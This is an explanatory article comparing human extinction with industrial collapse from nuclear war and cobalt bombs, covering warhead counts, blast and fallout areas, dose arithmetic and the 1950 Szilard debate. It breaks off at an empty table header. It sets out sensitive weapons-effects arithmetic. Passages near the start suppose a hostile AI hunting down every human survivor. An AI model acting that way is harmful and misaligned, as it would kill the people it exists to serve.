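# Nuclear arsenals, cobalt bombs and AI: the end of industrial civilization versus human extinction

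## What is the difference between human extinction and the end of industrial civilization?

Nuclear weapons could end industrial civilization without killing everyone. Most analysts who have calculated the effects of a large nuclear war reach some version of this conclusion, and some extend it to the cobalt bomb, a hypothetical weapon that would turn a mass of cobalt into long-lived radioactive dust and spread it over the Earth. Human extinction is the death of every human being, whereas the end of industrial civilization, or industrial collapse, is the lasting loss, over most of the world, of the power, fuel, fertilizer, transport and manufacturing on which modern populations depend. Someone can therefore think that an all-out nuclear war would probably cause industrial collapse but would be very unlikely to cause extinction.

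People who doubt that artificial intelligence could kill everyone argue that even nuclear arsenals, the most destructive machines yet built, would have difficulty reaching the last survivors. People who expect extinction from AI reply that a hostile AI might hunt down every survivor, which no warring state sets out to do.

Writers on both sides often conflate several kinds of catastrophe. Mass death can happen without an industrial collapse, in which power stations and other machinery stop running. The Second World War killed upwards of 60 million people, yet within a decade industry was growing fast in the countries that had lost the most. An industrial collapse would itself kill on an enormous scale, because 8.2 billion people eat from farms that need fertilizer and diesel, so the two would probably happen together.

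Calling a collapse unrecoverable means predicting that industrial society will never return. A dark age that ends after a thousand years therefore counts as a collapse with recovery, though people living in its first century couldn't know that it would end. Whether survivors could rebuild is a separate dispute. Extinction is the only one of these outcomes that has no degrees, but it need not happen immediately. A war could still cause extinction after leaving survivors, if they were too few or too scattered to keep having children, or if a second disaster killed them.

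A thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom shows how destruction might stop short of extinction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In the pessimistic version, law breaks down, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and famine and disease follow. The disintegration might end only when nobody can put together a bomb from stored materials or the scrap of ruined cities. Wrecking industry therefore also removes the means to continue the destruction, which stops with people still alive. But the collapse could become permanent, because the knowledge would survive or later physicists would rediscover it, and any society that learned again to make sheet glass and generators would face the same danger.

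Industrial collapse would not fully prevent the use of real weapons. Finished warheads can outlast the factories that made them, and Bostrom also mentions this possibility. A war that fires thousands of warheads within hours would also end before industrial decline could interrupt it.

### How far apart the outcomes lie

Discussions of this difference usually use the example of a war that kills 99% of humanity. The figure comes from an ethical thought experiment rather than a forecast. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the moral difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a war that killed 99% of people would leave about 82 million survivors.

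| Share killed | Survivors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 billion | World population in the mid-2010s |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | World population in the mid-1970s |
| 90% | 820 million | World population in the later 1700s |
| 99% | 82 million | Slightly fewer people than live in Germany |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | Fewer people than live in London |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | A large provincial city |
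| 99.9999% | 8,200 | A small town |
| 100% | 0 | Extinction |

A war that kills everyone causes only about 1% more deaths than a war that kills 99% of people, but the 99% war leaves 82 million survivors. Each extra nine in the left-hand column means finding and killing nine-tenths of the remaining survivors. Some forecasters treat a population of 5,000 as extinction. To reach that from 8.2 billion, the population has to shrink by a factor of about 1.6 million. Killing 99% shrinks it by a factor of 100, which is about a third of the way in powers of ten.

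The table measures how far a death toll is from extinction, which is a poor guide to how difficult extinction would be to cause. If deaths come from separate local causes, such as blast in one city and fallout downwind of another, the last survivors are people in places the weapons do not reach, and each further nine (from 99% dead to 99.9%, for example) is harder than the one before. But if a single cause acted everywhere, such as no food growing anywhere for long enough, the last several nines could be reached at about the same time. So the table cannot show that a nuclear war would leave survivors. It shows how much someone who predicts extinction still has to explain after the first eight billion deaths.

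### Published thresholds

Bostrom's threshold for "civilizational devastation" is near the top of the table. The term covers any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world GDP lasting more than a decade. He notes that 15% is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less.

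Bostrom deliberately sets his threshold below extinction. He asks whether some future technology could justify drastic remedies, such as far heavier surveillance or a world government, and thinks a reasonable person might accept them to prevent something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust, even if some people would survive it. The threshold also falls well short of industrial collapse. World output after inflation has roughly doubled since 2000, so halving it would return it to about the level of that year, when the world was thoroughly industrial. Reaching Bostrom's threshold therefore wouldn't imply the end of industry, let alone human extinction.

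Toby Ord, another philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, regardless of the number of deaths. Extinction qualifies, and so does a collapse from which humanity never recovers or a tyranny that nobody can ever escape. Bostrom uses a similar idea for a stricter version of his hypothesis, but he refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than of humanity. If AI systems killed every human and continued to exist, intelligent life from Earth would not have ended, so the event would count only if it had permanently blighted the future.

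Forecasters need questions that could in principle be settled by counting. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in world population to below 5,000.

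A few invented cases show where these definitions part.

| Case | Bostrom's devastation | Tournament | Ord's existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills 12% in a year; the economy soon recovers | Just short | Catastrophe | No |
| World output halves for 15 years; few people die | Yes | Neither | No |
| A war kills 99% in a year; descendants rebuild industry after 1,000 years | Yes | Catastrophe | Probably not |
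| A war kills 99% in a year; nobody ever rebuilds | Yes | Catastrophe | Yes |
| 4,000 people survive, and their descendants rebuild | Yes | Extinction | Probably not |

The third and fourth rows describe the same war with the same number of dead. Only Ord's definition distinguishes them, because it depends on what happens after everyone who lived through the war has died. In the last row, the tournament's rule counts humanity as extinct while a few thousand people are still alive. That is literally false, but the error is small in practice because so few people, scattered as they are, would have poor prospects.

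None of these thresholds marks industrial collapse. Bostrom's is above it, Ord's depends on what happens afterwards, and the tournament's are defined without reference to industry. In practice, most of the confusion comes from the word "existential". A writer who gives a figure for existential risk from nuclear war may mostly mean a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a reader who takes it as a figure for extinction will think the writer considers extinction more likely than they do.

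### Yield, dose and half-life

Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million tons. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The largest weapon ever tested, which the Soviet Union detonated in 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than three thousand times as much.

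Dose is the radiation energy that a body absorbs per kilogram of tissue. It is measured in grays, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. Older documents use the rad, which is a hundredth of a gray. The sievert adjusts the gray for the harm that different kinds of radiation do. The two units are equal for gamma rays, which are the main threat from fallout (the radioactive material that settles to the ground after a nuclear explosion). Four grays would warm a person by only about a thousandth of a degree, but that dose can kill because radiation damages DNA and destroys the cells that renew the blood and the lining of the gut.

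A whole-body dose of roughly 3 to 5 grays, received over a few hours or days, kills about half of people within two months if they get no medical treatment. Few people die of radiation sickness below 1 gray, and hardly anyone survives above 8 or 10. Good hospital care raises these thresholds, but most people would not have it after a nuclear war. The body repairs part of the damage over time, so 4 grays spread over several years is far less deadly than 4 grays over two days. Shelter also reduces the dose. Where fallout gives 0.05 grays an hour, a person in the open would receive 4 grays in 80 hours if the rate held steady, while a person behind walls that stop nine-tenths of the radiation would receive 0.4 grays.

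Radioactive material gives off less radiation over time as it decays. Its half-life is the time it takes for half of it to decay, and after ten half-lives about a thousandth remains. Material with a short half-life gives off intense radiation for a short time. Atom for atom, iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, initially decays nearly 1,400 times as fast as caesium-137, with a half-life of thirty years. A salted weapon is a nuclear weapon designed to make a chosen material radioactive and scatter it. The material has to decay fast enough to deliver a lethal dose, but slowly enough to remain dangerous after people leave shelter. Cobalt-60 is known as a salting material because its half-life of 5.3 years is a compromise between these requirements.

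### Warheads and limits in 2026

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington, publishes the standard public count of nuclear warheads. Its *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that nine countries held about 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026.

| Country | Military stockpile | Retired, awaiting dismantlement | Total |
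|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 0 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 0 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same totals, but this is weak confirmation because the same people wrote both. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report one outside check. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, about 200 more than their own figure. They estimate that 4,012 warheads worldwide were on missiles or at bomber bases in January, with 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Estimates for the smaller arsenals are more uncertain. Kristensen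 and colleagues think North Korea has made enough material for at least 90 warheads and has assembled perhaps 60.

The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and has fallen by more than four-fifths, mostly during the 1990s. It still falls slightly each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Usable stockpiles are growing again. SIPRI estimates that they grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, though part of that increase reflects new information about Russian forces. The reduction in the world total is partly reversible because the United States keeps about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled weapons in storage.

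The number of warheads per person has fallen more sharply since the Cold War than the total number of warheads, because the population has grown. In 1986 there was about one warhead for every 70,000 people. There is now one for every 670,000, and one deployed warhead for every two million. These ratios give a sense of how thinly today's arsenals would be spread across the world's population, but they are not casualty estimates, because fallout and famine can kill people far from any explosion.

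No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, since New START, signed in 2010, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* gives the treaty's limits as 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed strategic launchers on each side. Kristensen and colleagues count 1,796 deployed strategic warheads for Russia and 1,670 for the United States, but these higher figures don't prove a violation because they include bombs stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, an official report on 2024 said that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of that year.

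The treaty capped deployed weapons but not those in storage, so its end removes the limit on how many each side may keep ready to fire but does not by itself change how many warheads exist. Russia holds an estimated 810 strategic warheads in reserve, and the United States has about 1,930 undeployed warheads of all kinds. Either country could load some of these without building anything, and the other would now find it harder to detect. NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear security, lists the exchange of information and a standing channel for dialogue among the losses from the treaty's end.

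In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump at first told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but hours after the treaty lapsed he called instead for experts to work on a new and modernized one, DW reported. Within a week, Russia's foreign minister said that Moscow would observe the old limits for as long as it saw Washington doing the same (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*, Associated Press). Restraint therefore depends on what each government believes about the other.

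On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no mention of arms reduction talks in their declaration. China has consistently refused three-way negotiations, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for saying that dialogue on nuclear arms control would resume, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

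## How many people could blast, fire and ordinary fallout kill?

Published estimates of deaths from blast, fire and early fallout in a large US-Russian war range from about thirty million to several hundred million. Even the highest is well under a tenth of humanity, because each of these effects acts over a limited area, which physicists can estimate fairly well. Soot and famine might then kill far more people.

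### Heat and blast

An exploding nuclear weapon vaporizes itself within a millionth of a second. In a typical explosion, about 50% of the energy is released as blast, 35% as heat and light, and 15% as nuclear radiation, according to *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986), a review published by an international scientific committee.

The heat arrives first, from a fireball whose surface is briefly about as hot as the Sun's and which gives off nearly all its heat within about ten seconds. After a one-megaton explosion in the air, newspaper catches fire at about 6 calories per square centimetre, fabrics at 15, and wood and roofing at 30. Haze, smoke and hills block the heat, so the burned area depends a good deal on the weather. Pittock and colleagues expect a one-megaton air burst to start fires across 200 to 500 square kilometres in ordinary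 visibility, and across about 1,000 in very clear air with dry material on the ground.

The blast wave follows, a front of compressed air with a violent wind behind it. Engineers measure its strength in pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure. Windows break at 0.5 to 1 psi, and 5 psi crushes a wooden house. Pressure alone seldom causes severe injury below 10 psi, so blast kills mainly through collapsing buildings and flying debris. It also blows out some of the fires started by the heat, but it breaks gas pipes, opens buildings to the flames and cuts off firefighters' water.

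The 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb burned 13 square kilometres. The Nagasaki bomb was larger, at 21 kilotons, but burned only about 7 square kilometres because hills enclosed the fire. By 1981 the two bombs had killed about 210,000 people, or nearly 6,000 per kiloton. At that rate, the world's 12,187 warheads would kill about 7 billion people if each had a yield of 100 kilotons. This calculation exaggerates how easily nuclear weapons could cause extinction, because it assumes that every kiloton would explode over people packed as closely as they were in those two cities. It also wrongly assumes that destruction is proportional to yield.

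### Why destroyed area grows more slowly than yield

The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows as the cube root of its yield, because producing the same pressure at twice the distance means filling eight times the volume of air, which takes eight times the energy. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977), still the standard handbook, gives this rule for blast of every strength. People and buildings are spread over a surface, so the damage depends on the area covered, which grows as the square of the distance, or as yield to the power 2/3. A thousandfold increase in yield extends the same damage ten times as far, over a hundred times the area.

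The area affected by heat grows faster with yield than the area affected by blast, roughly as yield to the power 0.8. The area of heavy fallout grows almost in proportion to yield. These are approximate areas for one explosion, in square kilometres, from Pittock and colleagues.

| Yield | Blast of 5 psi (air burst) | Heat of 10 calories per square cm (air burst) | 450 rad of fallout in two days, no shelter (surface burst) |
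|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 34 | 65 | 100 |
| 500 kilotons | 100 | 290 | 500 |
| 1 megaton | 140 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 10 megatons | 660 | 3,800 | 10,000 |

Ten 100-kiloton warheads would flatten houses over 340 square kilometres, more than twice the area that a single one-megaton warhead would. As missiles became more accurate, the nuclear powers needed less yield to destroy a military target and moved to smaller warheads. Total megatonnage has therefore fallen proportionally more since the Cold War than the area the weapons could flatten.

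### Estimates for a US-Russian war

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (a research agency of the US Congress), estimated that a large attack would immediately kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, and that radiation would later kill millions of the survivors. US government calculations at the time put the deaths at 70 to 160 million Americans and roughly 50 to 100 million Soviet citizens (20% to 40% of the Soviet population). Together, that is 3% to 6% of the people then alive. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knew how many people would leave the cities or reach shelter.

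Two more recent estimates lie on either side of that total. *Plan A* (2019), a simulation by Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, estimated that an escalating war between Russia and NATO would kill 34 million people and injure 57 million within a few hours. The estimate excludes fallout, and many of the injured would die later because hospitals cannot treat that many burns even in peacetime. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022), in a study mainly about famine, estimated that a war with 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each would kill 360 million people directly. That is a little over 4% of the present world population, less than half the forecasting tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

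The gap between 34 million and 360 million comes largely from assumptions about how many warheads explode over crowded places and from how long deaths are counted, and no test can settle either. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) includes a large-war scenario with 2,000 warheads, 400 of them in or next to towns of more than 100,000 people. It gives no death toll and doesn't cover fallout, so most of the detailed public work on fallout still dates from the 1970s and 1980s.

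### How quickly fallout fades

Splitting uranium or plutonium produces several hundred kinds of radioactive atom. Many decay within minutes, so the radiation falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Between one hour and about six months after the explosion, the dose rate falls roughly as time to the power −1.2, or about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion.

If a meter reads 100 rad an hour (one gray an hour) one hour after the explosion, adding up the falling rate from then until hour *t* gives a total dose of 500 × (1 − *t*^−0.2) rad. By hour 48, the dose is 270 rad. The table shows doses calculated the same way for other times, and for a basement that stops nine-tenths of the radiation.

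| Time after the explosion | Dose rate in the open (rad an hour) | Total dose in the open (rad) | Total dose in the basement (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 hours | 10 | 160 | 16 |
| 2 days | 1 | 270 | 27 |
| 2 weeks | 0.1 | 340 | 34 |
| 6 months | 0.004 | 410 | 41 |

A person who stayed in the open for two days would receive about 270 rad, just below the range that kills half of people without treatment, and would become ill and might die. Someone who spent two weeks in the basement and then lived entirely outdoors would receive about 100 rad over six months, most of it slowly. Ordinary fallout kills mainly in the first few days, whereas the cobalt-60 from a salted weapon would lose only about an eighth of its radioactivity in a year.

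Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson (1986), in *Radioactive Fallout*, estimate that people who go about their normal lives, partly indoors, cut their dose by a factor of 2 or 3, while a basement cuts it by a factor of 10 to 20 and a purpose-built shelter by a factor of 10 to 10,000. For a one-megaton weapon that gets all its energy from fission, they calculate that sheltering in a basement that cuts the dose tenfold would shrink the area where people receive 450 rad in two days from 1,300 square kilometres to 130.

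Inside that smaller area, a basement doesn't give enough protection. Where the dose rate is 1,000 rad an hour one hour after the explosion, people behind the same walls would still receive 270 rad by the end of the second day. These estimates also assume that people can stay inside. Damaged cities would lose their piped water, and fallout would contaminate rivers and reservoirs downwind, so a family without stored water might have to go out while the radiation was still strong.

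### Where the fallout comes down

An explosion at ground level sucks soil into the fireball. Radioactive vapour condenses on the grains, some of them millimetres across, and roughly half the radioactivity falls to the ground within a day. In an air burst, the fireball never touches the ground, so the vapour condenses into specks mostly smaller than 0.02 millimetres. These stay aloft for weeks or years and lose most of their radioactivity before they land. Both bombs dropped on Japan were air bursts, at 500 metres or higher. Pittock and colleagues report estimates that the largest fallout doses among survivors were about 13 rad in Hiroshima and between 42 and 129 rad in Nagasaki.

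Even from surface bursts, fallout lands very unevenly. Shapiro and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately unrealistic case in which all the radioactivity from a one-megaton fission weapon reaches the ground after an hour and spreads evenly. It would then give a dose of 450 rad in two days across 50,000 square kilometres, and about a hundred such weapons could cover Europe. With realistic settling, the area receiving that dose is 1,300 square kilometres, nearly forty times smaller. About half of the radioactivity stays aloft on fine particles, more decays on the way down, and much of what lands falls close to the explosion, where the dose is already many times the lethal level. For the same reasons, it is a mistake to estimate deaths by dividing the world's radioactivity evenly among its inhabitants.

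The wind carries the rest of the fallout into long plumes, and winds at different heights can split a plume in two. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test at Bikini Atoll left potentially lethal fallout over about 5,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. That is a third of the area predicted by the rule of 1,000 square kilometres per megaton, though scientists had to reconstruct the pattern from readings on a few scattered islands. One crewman of a Japanese fishing boat died of the exposure.

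Plumes from many explosions can also overlap, and doses too small to kill on their own can then add up to a lethal one. Shapiro and colleagues describe a model of surface bursts on about 1,000 American population centres, in which some 20% of the country received at least 500 rad in a week, about three times the area found by treating the plumes as separate. Nearly all of the northeast received that dose, but only a few per cent of the Great Plains did. For a broader war, they treated the plumes as separate and estimated that about 7% of the land in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union would receive more than 450 rad in two days. MacCracken, in *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, likewise expects potentially lethal local fallout over several per cent of the northern hemisphere. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources, because both he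 and Shapiro worked at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and helped write the 1986 review.

The southern hemisphere would suffer little blast, fire or fallout. Nearly all the explosions would probably be in the north, and the heavy particles would land within hundreds of kilometres. Rain brings down most of the finer dust from the lower atmosphere within about a month, before much of it can cross the equator. Dust in the stratosphere travels south, but slowly enough for its radioactivity to decay on the way. SCOPE-ENUWAR's *Report of Workshop on Radiological Effects of Nuclear War* (1988) gives average doses over fifty years of 0.15 to 0.20 grays in the northern hemisphere and about 0.005 in the southern. The southern dose is about what people receive from natural sources in two years. Contaminated food and water might double it. Smoke would change air circulation and carry more dust south,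 but Shapiro and colleagues still found southern doses about twenty times lower than northern ones.

### Strikes on nuclear power plants

A nuclear explosion could scatter the radioactive material that has built up over years in a reactor's core and stored spent fuel. The weapon's own fallout would still give most of the dose during the first days, but the reactor's material decays more slowly and would contaminate the land downwind for decades. Pessimistic calculations from the 1980s assumed that explosions would vaporize nuclear facilities and loft their contents like bomb debris. Including this material roughly tripled the estimated fifty-year dose in the worst-affected northern latitudes, to around 100 rad. Spread over fifty years, that dose would cause a great many cancers but not radiation sickness.

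### Could the whole arsenal cover the Earth?

In 2020 Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher on catastrophic risks, estimated whether the world's nuclear weapons could reach every inhabited place. He assumed 14,000 warheads, roughly the number then in existence, with a yield of one megaton each. He used NUKEMAP, an online calculator of weapon effects, to estimate that each warhead would flatten most houses over 155 square kilometres. If it exploded on the ground, it would also spread fallout of more than 100 rad an hour over about 8,000 square kilometres. Together, the warheads could cover 2.17 million square kilometres with blast and 112 million with fallout. Ladish concluded that blast could not kill everyone and that fallout could do so only in principle, because in practice some areas would escape and many people would have shelter.

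His comparison contains a mistake that makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. He gives the Earth's land area as 510 million square kilometres, which is the area of its whole surface, including the oceans. The land area is about 149 million, so his fallout would cover three quarters of it rather than about a fifth. The same mistake inflates his figure for urban land, which he took as 2% of the total, or 10.2 million square kilometres. Two per cent of the actual land area is only 3 million, and his blast total would cover more than 70% of that.

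Other assumptions push the answer the opposite way. Ladish used an average yield of about 1 megaton to be on the safe side, though his best guess was about 100 kilotons. The National Academies' scenario for a large war averages about 400 kilotons, but it rounds yields into broad classes that don't represent any country's actual weapons. Ladish also reasoned that since 400 rad kills half of people, 100 rad an hour would kill most of those without shelter. But NUKEMAP gives the rate one hour after the explosion, and it drops steeply from there. Most of an 8,000-square-kilometre plume is also far enough downwind that the dust arrives hours later. At a place on the edge where it arrived after five hours, a person in the open would receive about 130 rad by the end of the second day.

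This table repeats the calculation with the current warhead count and two more realistic yields. The last two rows are arithmetic, not published estimates, with blast area scaled as yield to the power 2/3 and fallout area scaled in proportion to yield. The final column uses Pittock and colleagues' figure of 1,000 square kilometres per megaton. Areas are in millions of square kilometres, with the share of the world's land in brackets.

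| Assumptions | Blast | Fallout above 100 rad an hour after one hour | Fallout dose of 450 rad in two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish: 14,000 warheads of 1 megaton | 2.17 (1.5%) | 112 (75%) | 14 (9%) |
| 12,187 warheads of 400 kilotons | 1.0 (0.7%) | 39 (26%) | 4.9 (3%) |
| 12,187 warheads of 100 kilotons | 0.41 (0.3%) | 9.7 (7%) | 1.2 (0.8%) |

Some assumptions behind every row overstate the damage. Every weapon explodes, including the retired ones, and none is held back or destroyed before launch. The blast column assumes air bursts and the fallout columns assume surface bursts, so the same warhead could not produce both results. However, the fallout columns may understate the lethal area because they treat each plume separately. If overlap tripled that area, as it did in the American example, the middle row would rise to about 10% of the land.

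These percentages of land would also badly understate the deaths if the explosions were concentrated in towns and cities, where more than half of people live. But extinction depends on the places that the weapons miss. Even Ladish's inflated fallout total leaves about 37 million square kilometres uncovered, nearly four times the area of the United States, and people with good shelter could survive in much of the rest. His conclusion about blast and radiation still holds after the corrections. The margin is narrower than he thought if his original assumptions are kept, and wider if realistic yields are used. He put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would cause human extinction below 1%, and attributed most of that remaining risk to effects on the climate.

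## Could a cobalt bomb kill everyone?

A cobalt bomb probably couldn't kill everyone, although no law of physics rules it out. Giving a lethal dose to people over most of the Earth would take more explosive power than all of today's nuclear weapons combined, and the dust would fall unevenly enough to leave some people alive. No country is publicly known to have built even a small cobalt bomb. The idea has lasted because cobalt-60 decays too slowly for people to wait it out in a basement, as they could with ordinary fallout.

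### Szilard's warning

On 26 February 1950, four scientists discussed the hydrogen bomb on the University of Chicago Round Table, a national NBC radio programme. President Truman had announced at the end of January that the United States would develop the weapon, but nobody had yet made one work. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist on the panel, had helped to persuade the American government to take up atomic energy in 1939. He said a country could adapt hydrogen bombs to produce a radioactive element with a life of about five years, which would settle over the whole Earth as dust. He calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be enough to kill everybody.

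The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the transcript in April, with a footnote in which Szilard named cobalt as an example and estimated the dose. If the dust lay evenly over the Earth's surface, a person exposed to it would receive about 10,000 roentgens by the time it had decayed (roughly 100 grays, for gamma rays). He noted that 1,000 roentgens would kill if they came quickly, but that a dose spread over years would have to be larger to kill.

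Szilard asked on air who would want to kill everybody on Earth. He was worried that countries would threaten to do it. If America were about to win a ten-year war against Russia, he said, the Russians might announce that they would set off such bombs unless the advance stopped. He didn't know whether either country would carry out such a threat, but he thought neither would dare to test the other's, so both could become invincible. (Herman Kahn later called such a device a doomsday machine.) The four had also been discussing whether to move 30 to 60 million Americans out of the cities for civil defence, at a cost of many billions of dollars a year, and Szilard pointed out that this would give no protection against radioactivity.

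The chemist Harrison Brown, also on the programme, had already described a regional version. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* reported that Brown thought bombs exploded in the Pacific 1,000 miles west of California could send radioactivity across the whole United States, reaching New York in about five days. Szilard was more cautious, saying that nobody yet knew enough meteorology to tell whether the winds would put the dust where an attacker wanted it. He agreed with Brown's ironic conclusion that killing everyone would be easier than killing only the people of one country.

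David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the four scientists three days later as "oracles of annihilation". He complained that they were spreading hopelessness and might have given the Russians ideas. Szilard replied in the New York Herald Tribune that Lilienthal had called their statements frightening but had not called them untrue. He wrote that if a house was actually on fire, he opposed keeping it secret for fear of scaring the occupants.

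James Arnold, a young chemist at the University of Chicago, checked the claim in the Bulletin that October. He thought a bomb that could kill nearly everyone might be possible, but would take five or ten years and cost between $4 billion and $40 billion, according to a newspaper account of the time, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*. The upper figure was more than a tenth of US economic output in 1950. Arnold saw no immediate danger that anyone would attempt it, and he doubted that the bomb could kill everyone. The Harvard Crimson's *Science Column* (1950) summarized his conclusion as "some areas relatively uncontaminated, some people relatively alive".

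Arnold and Szilard disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Szilard had calculated the dose from an even layer of dust, and Arnold mainly doubted that the layer would be even.

### Why a half-life of five years is worrying

Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years. Each atom that decays turns into stable nickel and gives off two gamma rays with a combined energy of about 2.5 million electronvolts (MeV). A huge explosion throws dust into the upper atmosphere, and the dust takes months or years to come down all over the world. A substance with a half-life of a few days would be almost gone by then.

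A very long half-life is also a drawback, because the isotope releases its radiation slowly. In the broadcast, the physicist Hans Bethe worried about carbon-14, which hydrogen bombs create in the air and which lasts for thousands of years. But atom for atom, carbon-14 decays about a thousand times more slowly than cobalt-60, and its radiation is too weak to reach the organs from outside the body. Szilard answered that it would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs to endanger life this way.

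*Nuclear Weapons Frequently Asked Questions* (Carey Sublette, 1998), a widely used online reference, compares the gamma radiation from cobalt-60 with that from the fallout of an ordinary hydrogen bomb of the same size that gets much of its energy from fission. The one-hour figure in the right-hand column below is Sublette's. The later figures are calculated from it using the decay rule for ordinary fallout (time to the power −1.2) and the slower decay of cobalt-60.

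| Time after the explosion | Sublette's comparison | From the decay rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Ordinary fallout 15,000 times stronger | Starting point |
| 1 week | Ordinary fallout 35 times stronger | 32 times |
| 1 month | Ordinary fallout 5 times stronger | 5.6 times |
| 6 months | About equal | Cobalt 1.5 times stronger |
| 1 year | Cobalt 8 times stronger | Cobalt 3 times stronger |
| 5 years | Cobalt 150 times stronger | Cobalt 13 times stronger |

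The early ratios agree well, but the last two differ because the rule holds for only about six months, so the mismatch doesn't count against Sublette. After that, ordinary fallout fades faster than the rule predicts, and cobalt becomes even more radioactive by comparison. After about 75 years, the longest-lived fission products are again more radioactive than the cobalt, though both are weak by then.

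By the same numbers, someone who stood in the open from the first hour onwards would eventually receive about the same total dose from cobalt as from ordinary fallout. But two weeks in a perfect shelter would avoid roughly four-fifths of the dose from ordinary fallout, and only about half of one per cent of the dose from cobalt. For people far away, where the dust arrived a month after the explosion, cobalt would give about eight times the dose of ordinary fallout. So cobalt would be a poor choice for killing people just downwind in the first week, and would have an advantage only over long distances and long times.

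### One gram per square kilometre

People often claim online that 510 tonnes of cobalt-60 would be enough to kill everyone. That is one gram for each of the 510 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface, oceans included.

A gram of cobalt-60 undergoes about 42 trillion decays a second. Spread over a square kilometre, that is 42 million decays a second on each square metre. Physicists convert decays into a dose using a coefficient, which is the dose a person standing on the ground receives for each decay per square metre. *External Exposure to Radionuclides in Air, Water and Soil* (Bellamy, Samuels and colleagues, 2025), a reference published by the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives adult coefficients of 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁶ sieverts for ground contaminated with caesium-134 and 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁵ for lanthanum-140. For strong gamma emitters like these, the coefficient is nearly proportional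 to the gamma energy of each decay, at about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per MeV. Cobalt-60 emits 2.5 MeV per decay, so its coefficient should be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Multiplying this by 42 million decays a second gives a dose rate of about 0.24 millisieverts an hour. A person who never went indoors would receive about 2 sieverts in the first year. The cobalt-60 coefficient in the 1993 edition of the same federal guidance, which was calculated for perfectly smooth ground, is about 50% higher and would give a dose of nearly 3 sieverts. Real ground is rough and absorbs some of the rays, so the lower figure is probably more accurate.

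The same check supports Szilard's numbers. If cobalt captured all of his 50 tons of neutrons, it would yield about 3,000 tonnes of cobalt-60, or 5.8 grams per square kilometre. The modern coefficient then gives a total dose of about 93 sieverts by the time the cobalt has decayed, close to his 10,000 roentgens. The 510-tonne claim is therefore based on about a sixth of the cobalt Szilard had in mind.

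The table gives doses in sieverts for both amounts. The dose for people who spend part of their time indoors is the outdoor dose divided by 2.5, the middle of the range that Shapiro and colleagues give for normal life. The basement dose is for a basement that blocks 90% of the radiation.

| Cobalt-60 on the ground | Way of life | First year | First five years | Until it has all decayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
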